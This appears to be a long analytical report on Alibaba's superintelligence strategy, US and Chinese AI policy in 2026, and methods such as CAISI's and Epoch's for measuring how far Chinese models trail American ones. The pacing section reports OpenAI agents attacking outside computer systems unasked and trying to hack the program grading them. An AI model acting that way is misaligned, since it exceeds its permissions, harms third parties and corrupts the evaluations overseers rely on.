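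Alibaba reported two smaller experiments alongside this one. In the first, Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs another Qwen model to a chip it had not previously worked with, and raised the output of each running copy by 96 percent. In the second, it spent more than 60 hours redesigning a small part of a chip and reduced its area by 42 percent. Speed and area are harder to manipulate than an index, but the percentages depend on how good the starting versions were. All three experiments show AI doing technical work that people used to do, which American laboratories also report. None shows that the model is getting better at improving itself.

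### Research aim or sales pitch

These statements may be partly marketing. Wu gave both speeches at a conference for cloud customers, and in both he described a path to superintelligence that involves a huge increase in the tokens Alibaba sells. The consultancy Forrester read the 2025 announcements in roughly this way, calling superintelligence a possibly distant goal and the cloud strategy practical. By July 2026, according to 赵, in *阿里云WAIC论坛： “AI爆发不靠一两颗芯片*, Alibaba Cloud was presenting AI agents as the cloud's new "first user". Agents that work around the clock would need far more computing than people who ask a chatbot a few questions a day.

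But Wu also says that customers already want more computing than Alibaba can supply, and if so, the company has little need to attract more of them. He has more reason to persuade investors, who must accept years of heavy spending before they know whether it will be profitable. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba's shares rose by as much as 11 percent on the day of the February 2025 announcement, and gave the company's growing ambition in AI as one possible reason.

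Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan over three years, or about 32 billion a quarter if spread evenly, and in 2025 Wu said he expected each year's total to be roughly equal. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capital spending was about 67.7 billion yuan, up 75 percent from a year earlier, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). That is more than double the planned pace, though some of the money may not have gone to AI.

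Cloud revenue is growing quickly too. Alibaba (2026) reported that year-on-year growth rose from 13 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to 36 percent a year later. In the second quarter of 2026, AI cloud and computing services brought in about 48.4 billion yuan, 45 percent more than a year before, though this may not be quite the same measure as cloud revenue. Alibaba is therefore spending more on equipment than these services bring in. This spending shows that Alibaba expects much more demand for AI, but it is little evidence of whether the company is pursuing superintelligence, because the same chips can train Qwen or serve customers.

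The Qwen team now works in Token Foundry, a unit of the business group Alibaba Token Hub. Liu Dayiheng, who leads its work on language models, first appeared on Apsara's main stage in September. He presented the plans for Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 and reported that Qwen3.8-Max's revenue from users had grown 8.5-fold, compared with the previous model, in the two months since its release. Liu's report of revenue growth suggests that Alibaba expects its researchers to care about sales, whereas Liang says researchers at DeepSeek have no performance targets.

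Alibaba's record on open models points the same way. In the 2025 speech, Wu said that open-source models would create far more value than closed ones and that Qwen would be the "Android" of the AI era. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max the same day but kept its weights closed. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says that Alibaba had kept every earlier model in Max, its top line, closed since the line began in January 2025. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, shortly after Moonshot published those of Kimi K3, but kept the September update and Qwen4-Max closed. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* says that small and medium-sized Qwen 4 models will be open.

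This policy makes sense for a cloud company because free small models attract developers, who may later rent its computers or pay for the flagship. By September 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 open models, which people had downloaded over 3 billion times. DeepSeek gives away even its strongest models, but Alibaba seems to publish its best one only when a rival's open model might draw developers away.

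Alibaba and DeepSeek differ most in how much they try to do. Liang has ruled out video and 3D generation, and for now world models too. Alibaba makes all three, as well as models for music, speech, images and simultaneous interpreting. It also sells office software, a voice recorder and an agent platform for phones, and designs its own Zhenwu AI chips. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told Beijing Business Today that covering models, chips and data centres at once requires a lot of coordination and technical experience, and that success is far from certain.

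Some of this range follows from Wu's theory. If superintelligence needs raw data from the physical world, models that see, hear and predict how a scene will change are part of the research. Liang puts robots last on his roadmap, so he can leave such models until later. A music generator has a less obvious connection to superintelligence, but Alibaba can sell it to cloud customers.

Alibaba could make money from AI without pursuing AGI, which is the best evidence that it means what it says about AGI. As Wu told the JPMorgan analyst, the cloud business profits from anyone's models. Alibaba could host DeepSeek and Kimi and save the cost of training a rival, yet it plans models several times larger than any it has built. A cloud company might still want its own flagship model to give customers a reason to choose its cloud. I doubt Wu would keep paying for superintelligence research if the cloud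 business stopped growing, whereas Liang says he would turn to selling API access only if AI itself stopped improving.

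## What the US laboratories and the two governments say they want

By 2025, the heads of the leading US laboratories were talking about superintelligence as openly as Alibaba's Eddie Wu does. In the autumn of 2026, the leaders of the two strongest, OpenAI and Anthropic, began asking for limits on how fast anyone develops it, but they still want to lead, as do the US and Chinese governments.

### What the laboratories are aiming for

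The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nobody has agreed how to count that work or how much of it "most" is. OpenAI also worried in the charter that the last stage of development could become a race with no time for safety. It promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to help it instead, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. Eight years later, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still competing with one another.

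In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI in the traditional sense and was turning its attention to superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In an October 2024 essay he described it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. That is closer to superintelligence than to OpenAI's AGI. Anthropic's declared mission is to see the world safely through the arrival of such systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that building them helps because a successful company can pull others towards safer habits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He concedes that being ahead also speeds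 up the whole field.

Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to "solve intelligence", and he uses the term AGI only for a system with all the cognitive abilities people have. In 2023 his researchers proposed a scale of levels to replace a single threshold, so people could agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether the race is over. A "competent" AGI matches at least the median skilled adult across a wide range of mental tasks, and a "virtuoso" AGI matches the top 1 percent.

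Meta came to the goal late, with Mark Zuckerberg announcing in January 2024 that it was working towards general intelligence. In July 2025 he changed the aim to "personal superintelligence", an assistant that has detailed knowledge of its users and helps them do whatever they want. He contrasted this with using superintelligence to automate all valuable work.

In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to make sure that American AI prevailed over authoritarian Chinese AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that keeping American model weights secret would not stop China from getting them, because spies could steal them, and that openness would help the United States more than secrecy. A year later he warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

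Amodei takes the hardest line. In early 2025 he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek had joined the three to five American companies able to make models at or near the frontier, and he therefore wanted tighter chip controls. eWeek's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he has since compared selling AI chips to China with giving nuclear weapons to North Korea. The article, which covers talks from early 2026, also reports that he and Hassabis are open to slowing down somewhat if Chinese companies agree to do the same. Hassabis estimated that those companies were about six months behind.

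### The turn of autumn 2026

Amodei had been warning about AI for years. In January 2026 he published a 20,000-word essay on the risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. But Amodei had not asked companies to slow down. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

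Amodei changed his mind in September, and gives two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

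He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as those at the testing organisation METR, work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. They check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government support, since agreements between competitors can break the law.
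- **Coordination with authoritarian governments.** The United States seeks an agreement with China, as far as anyone can verify one, and keeps its export controls.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Two weeks later President Trump gathered the industry at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the companies were to press ahead and police themselves. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start".

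Amodei went further in his second essay, on 30 November, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment, the problem of getting models to do what their developers intend. Smaller experiments continued, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

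On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal to limit how much smarter than people AI may become, whereas Amodei had written mostly about speed. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control.

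Any such limit needs a number. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, one takes the probabilities it gave to the tokens that did come next, averages their negative logarithms, and raises *e* to that average:

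perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity is better. A laboratory can calculate it during pretraining, long before there is a product to test.

A cap on perplexity would leave a large loophole, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the cap could move its chips to post-training and keep improving its models. Comparing companies would also require a shared test text that they all kept out of their training data, and a correction for the different ways models divide text into tokens.

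A cap would bind Chinese companies only if they accepted it. Compliance would be fairly easy to check for DeepSeek, whose weights are public. Checking Qwen4-Max, or an unreleased model in either country, would require inspectors or the company's cooperation.

### How a lead could buy time

Amodei says pacing would give laboratories time for safety work while the United States kept its lead. His position rests on an older argument that the United States should stay ahead of China so that it has time to be careful near the end of the race. That argument has three parts, and each could be wrong even if the others are right.

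Any plan to use an American lead depends on the United States having one. In a paper about 2028, Anthropic bases its case mainly on computing power, where it says democracies are well ahead, and concludes that their main task is to avoid squandering that advantage. The American lead in released models has been less steady. Hassabis estimated it at six months in early 2026. In July, after the new Moonshot and Alibaba models, Chow reported that it had seemingly shrunk to weeks. By the autumn, American companies had widened it again.

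The leader must also still be ahead when the slowdown ends, so it can gain no more time for safety work than the length of its lead. Suppose China is six months behind and keeps up its present pace, while American companies slow to half speed. China catches up after 12 months, by which time the Americans have made the progress they would otherwise have made in six. They have therefore gained six months for safety work. If they had stopped completely, China would have caught up after six months, and the gain would have been the same.

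Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two". A six-month lead is too short for that unless China slows down too, which may be why he wants both an agreement with Beijing and export controls. China might slow down without an agreement, since its companies partly follow American ones and would have less to follow. Anthropic's own six-week delay is only about a quarter of a six-month lead, and the US would lose less of its lead if Anthropic's American rivals carried on.

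Ordinary safety rules would hold back US laboratories much less than a slowdown would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that such rules would add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. On that estimate, a country able to train models 10 times as large as China's could still train models about 9.8 times as large. This is a good argument against the claim that any regulation would let China win, but it doesn't apply to a cap on capabilities, which could set the US back by far more than 2 percent.

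Finally, the laboratories must use the time well. Amodei calls current models a gold mine for research into what goes wrong, and embedded evaluators could at least check that the research was being done. But Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Being at or near the front at the time didn't make OpenAI cautious.

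In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei also suggested that the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI can help build better AI. A country that uses a lead of a few months to slow down and make its models safe gives up some of that chance.

### Two kinds of critic

Some critics think slowing down would let China win the race. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) made this case within days of the September essay and sided with Trump, who was posting about the race that week. The worry is more serious if AI has begun to speed up its own development. In an ordinary year a country can make up a six-week delay, but if each model helps build the next, a country six weeks ahead may use that time to extend its lead. But mistakes would also be most dangerous during such an acceleration, which strengthens the case for slowing down.

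Other critics object to the race itself. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when energy, manufacturing, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those, and how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* likewise criticises the belief that whoever reaches AGI first wins, which it says is common among American policymakers and think tanks.

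These critics argue persuasively that a race makes each side less careful, and Amodei largely agrees with them about commercial competition. Their arguments are less useful to a government that expects the other side to continue. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

Some companies also have a financial interest in the race. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how defence contractors prospered as Washington took up the idea of a contest with China, with Palantir winning contracts worth up to $10 billion. A company's financial interest is a good reason to want evaluators who are independent of it, although it doesn't make the company's argument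 wrong.

### What Washington means by winning

The Biden administration imposed the chip controls partly out of a belief that the first country to reach AGI might gain permanent dominance, according to Transformer. The Trump administration speaks of a race more freely. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 says "The AI race is America's to win" and calls itself a "roadmap to victory".

They define victory more broadly than reaching AGI first, arguing that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits. The measures fit that aim. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists deregulation, data centres, chip manufacturing, support for open models, retraining for workers, research into how models work and tests of foreign models. A government could carry out nearly all of this without believing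 in AGI. By July 2026, according to Chow, Washington was debating how tightly to guard access to its best models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and how to get more of the world to use American AI.

In September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official use, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced as the start of a new era. In US government documents, the term can now mean any AI, including systems far less capable than what Altman or Wu means by superintelligence. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports a White House statement that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed on the new term at their summit that month. *Urgent* (2026), a report on the same summit by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, still uses "artificial intelligence".

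At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to both sides' statements reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that it threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Within a week of the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

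In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, sounded more willing to work with China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. Trump's position leaves room for exchanging testing methods, but not for Amodei's third step, an agreement that slows both countries.

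### "AI Plus" and the five-year plan

In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent plans are mostly about getting people to use the technology.

China's main AI policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council published in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for more than 70 percent of the relevant sectors and users to have adopted smart devices, AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. It is far from clear how officials would measure this, but local governments can act on it by putting AI into hospitals and factories, whereas they could do very little about a target of reaching AGI by 2030.

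In its proposals for the current five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, China's Communist Party called for the use of AI across all industries and for the country to seize the commanding heights of AI's industrial applications. The party, too, describes a competition, but one over applications.

The two governments differ less than these slogans suggest. The American plan also promotes the use of AI by workers and businesses, and Chinese policy also supports basic research and domestic chips. The countries differ more clearly in who talks about AGI. In the United States, its most prominent advocates run companies that the president invites to the White House, and officials have adopted some of their vocabulary. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba have declared AGI as their goal, while the central government's main AI policy sets different goals.

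### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. The commission's report contained little direct evidence of a matching Chinese programme.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have studied Chinese research for years. They make the more careful argument that Americans look for AGI in the wrong place, because China is pursuing several routes besides large language models. In a 2025 study with Daniel Chou, they described how Wuhan is putting AI into industry and public life so that the AI can learn from the physical world. On this view, AI Plus may itself be a route to AGI. Wu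 similarly argues that superintelligence will need raw data from the real world.

Chinese authorities also support the goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese term for AGI. The next month, Beijing's city government published measures to promote it, and a state-backed institute in the city has the term in its name. More recently, the national AI fund bought shares in DeepSeek, whose founder says AGI is the company's whole purpose.

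Each of these facts has a weaker reading. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would cover an ordinary chatbot, and the Politburo didn't define it. Chinese cities often publish plans for whatever technology is in favour. The national fund put 1 billion yuan into a funding round of more than 50 billion, which is a small stake if the government thought DeepSeek might decide the balance of power.

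Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the analyst Selina Xu argued the other side in the *New York Times* in August 2025, writing that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. Schmidt came to this view after chairing the national commission that warned in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a historical reason why China's approach might be wise. He argues that in earlier industrial revolutions, the countries that spread a new technology widely gained the most, even when they had not invented it.

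The best evidence for this side is Beijing's chip policy. In 2025, partly to protect domestic chipmakers, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, which Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell them. If Beijing expected AGI within a few years and thought the first country to build it would dominate, it would hardly turn away computing power while its laboratories were short of it. It might do so if it expected a long contest and wanted to stop depending on American suppliers.

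The public evidence better supports Schmidt and Xu's view of China's central government. A secret programme is possible, but a very large one would need chips and researchers that China's companies already compete for. However, most of the evidence dates from before AI began to speed up AI research noticeably. Chinese leaders also read OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements, so their aims may have changed.

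Beijing's intentions matter less to the argument about a US lead than they seem to, because DeepSeek and Alibaba would close the gap if American companies slowed down, whether or not the Politburo believed in AGI. An agreement to slow both sides would still need Beijing's support, because only the Chinese government could make Chinese companies comply. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals might accept a limit on superintelligence more readily than one racing to build it, unless it suspected that the limit was meant to keep China behind the United States.

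## How "months behind" is measured

Estimates in 2026 of how far Chinese companies were behind ranged from weeks to two years. Such a figure normally means the lag, which is how long ago the leader first had the capability the follower has now. Two organisations calculate it from test results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs the tests itself. Epoch AI, a research group, combines its own results with scores that others have published.

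Both place all models on one scale of capability, then find when American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. The measured gap depends on which tests go into the scale and on how one interprets a record of progress that changes only when a company releases a model.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentages are hard to compare across tests, because 40 percent on a hard benchmark may take more ability than 95 percent on an easy one. Schools have the same problem with pupils who sit different exams, and item response theory (IRT) is a statistical method for solving it. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. CAISI (2026) gives the chance that model i solves task j as:

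pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model solves the task half the time. When its ability is one unit above the difficulty, it succeeds 73 percent of the time. The success rate is 88 percent at two units above and 27 percent at one unit below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7.

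A computer estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together by searching for the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves many such tasks gets a high ability. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough to link them.

CAISI converts the results into points similar to chess Elo ratings. An extra 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a given task. An extra 400 multiplies them by ten, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers a later test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute.

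### DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.5

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains, using DeepSeek's recommended settings with the model at its maximum effort. It published the results on 1 May.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real programs) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
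| | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience (olympiad and PhD-level problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (visual puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 (contest problems) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 (contest problems) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
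| | SMT 2025 (contest problems) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All five | CAISI points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

V4 beat Opus 4.6, which was then two to three months old, on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, and nearly matched it on GPQA-Diamond. DeepSeek's technical report, which used benchmarks DeepSeek chose, also put V4 about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which DeepSeek had not reported, V4 scored 14 to 17 percentage points below Opus 4.6 and 33 to 39 below GPT-5.5. PortBench and this ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out benchmarks, meaning their questions are not public.

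CAISI found that V4 performed much like GPT-5 overall, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It also fitted trend lines to each country's record-setting models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and found that the American line tends to run roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4, which multiplies its odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5 has odds of 14 to 1 and solves it about 93 percent of the time. V4 succeeds about 7 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. The margins of error make little difference to these percentages.

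Most of the gaps in the table are much smaller than that. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds are 78 to 22 and V4's are 44 to 56, a ratio of only 4.5. One reason is that a benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither solves, which shrinks the measured gap. Another is that the formula assumes GPT-5.5 has the same advantage on every kind of task. In the table, its advantage is large in hacking and abstract puzzles and almost absent in contest mathematics, although a lead there is hard to detect because every model scores above 90 percent.

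### An American examiner

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that the gap is widening in CAISI's chart but holding fairly steady in the Artificial Analysis index.

There are grounds for the suspicion. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI published its first test of DeepSeek in September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement from its parent agency, NIST, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". Outsiders also cannot check PortBench. CAISI built the test and keeps the tasks secret, and it had not yet described PortBench in any detail when it published V4's score. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also means that readers have to trust CAISI.

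CAISI replies that it committed to the suite in advance, so it did not select benchmarks after seeing V4's results. The suite could still lean towards weaknesses that were already known. In the 2025 test, on 19 benchmarks, DeepSeek's models had trailed most in software engineering and cybersecurity. In CAISI's test that November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking showed a similar pattern. It scored 40 percent on a hacking benchmark, against 73.5 percent for GPT-5, but finished slightly ahead of GPT-5 in one of the mathematics contests.

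The measured lag also depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI weights them equally, which is reasonable but not the only option. It gave V4 only one test in cybersecurity and one in abstract reasoning, so those two tests probably had a large influence on the total. The lag would have been shorter if mathematics and science had counted for more.

It therefore helps to have a second examiner without a government mandate, and Epoch has tested many of the same models.

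### Epoch's index and its slopes

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also rests on item response theory, but it works with a model's overall score on each benchmark and gives each benchmark a slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, its ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50 percent. The slope, α (alpha), determines how quickly scores rise around that point.

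Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A score near the middle of the range therefore indicates a model's capability more precisely on a steep benchmark than on a shallow one. CAISI's formula has no slope, which amounts to assuming that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch estimates the slopes from the results instead of setting weights by hand, though people still choose which benchmarks to include. Epoch introduced the index with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models.

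Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to those two, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others. It leaves out any model without at least four benchmark results between 10 and 90 percent, because results near either end are weak evidence of capability. According to Epoch, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch calculates all the scores together, so new results can change existing ones. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 155.1 in the data Epoch published in May 2026 to 152.6 in September's.

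V4 Pro scores 149.2 points in the September table, just below GPT-5 (released in August 2025) and above o3-pro (June 2025). Epoch therefore estimates that V4 was 8.5 to 10.5 months behind when it was released. Epoch's tests overlap only partly with CAISI's, and Epoch has no instructions to assess an adversary, so its estimate is good evidence that CAISI did not slant its tests to get a figure of eight months.

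It is weaker evidence about China as a whole. CAISI described V4 as the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scores slightly higher on Epoch's scale, at 151.0. Measured the same way, Kimi K2.6 was 5.0 to 6.4 months behind, though its margin of error overlaps with V4's.

### Seven months since 2023, four months in 2026

Epoch AI has published two average lags, which measure different things. Using data up to December 2025, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In an earlier version of that second comparison, in the autumn of 2025, Epoch found a lag of three months.

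The seven-month figure is based on comparing models by country, and the four-month figure on comparing open models with closed ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max therefore counts as Chinese in the first comparison but is grouped with Claude and GPT in the second, while OpenAI's and Google's open models are in the other group. This made little difference in early 2026, when the best open models were Chinese and the best closed ones were American.

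The two averages differ more in the periods they cover. The average since 2023 includes the year or so when GPT-4 topped the index. Epoch AI found that no model has since led for much more than three months. DeepSeek-V2 came out almost 14 months after GPT-4 and still scored slightly lower, which probably accounts for the maximum gap. The minimum gap is consistent with DeepSeek-R1, which appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning models and beat their scores. Comparing the two averages therefore doesn't show that China had gained three months on the United States by May.

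The counting method probably also shortens the four-month figure for open models. Epoch puts the same gap at 8 points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, and at 14 points a year, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months. Points may not convert exactly to months when progress comes in jumps, but four months looks like the low end of what these scores support.

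Most other comparisons of open and closed models show a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open model. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

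Public benchmarks may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than developers of closed models do. If so, the index understates the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by people who run WeirdML, compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

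Private tests can err in the other direction. To keep their questions secret, testers may run an open model through an outside company that promises to keep no data, and some of these companies run the models badly, which can lower their scores. CAISI guarded against this by running V4 itself on cloud chips and checking that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

### The lag of Kimi K3, calculated several ways

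After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) tested whether China had caught up, using several calculations from the same scores in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Epoch had not yet published an ECI for K3, so scaling01 used the early results to estimate it at 155.5, with a 90 percent interval from 153.9 to 158.2.

The simplest method is to find the last American record-holder below that score and the first one above it. These were GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. They came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before K3's announcement. Because K3 scored between them, 5.3 months is slightly too long and 4.4 months is probably a little too short.

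Another method fits a line to each country's record-setting models and measures the time between the lines at the same score, which gave a gap of 6.1 months. scaling01 prefers this method because it depends less on exact release dates. But it assumes steady progress, so it would hide a sudden Chinese advance if K3 were the start of one. In July it didn't look like one, because K3's preliminary score was exactly on the Chinese trend line, according to thezvi's *On Kimi K3*.

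The forward lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 set that level at the estimated ECI of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, launched on 7 April 2026. The Chinese trend line reaches 161 in early March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Moonshot's trend reaches it in 8.6 months and Z.ai's in 8.8, both at the end of December 2026. These estimates are very uncertain, and the range for the national trend alone is 8.7 to 14.4 months.

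These forward lags are counted from April, when Mythos Preview appeared. The same forecasts imply that China would need another five to eight months from mid-July. People who quote a forward lag seldom say which starting point they mean.

If both sides follow straight lines, the two kinds of lag are related in a simple way. Let g be the gap in points, and let the leader gain r₁ points a year and the follower r₂. Then:

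lag = g / r₁  
forward lag, counted from today = g / r₂

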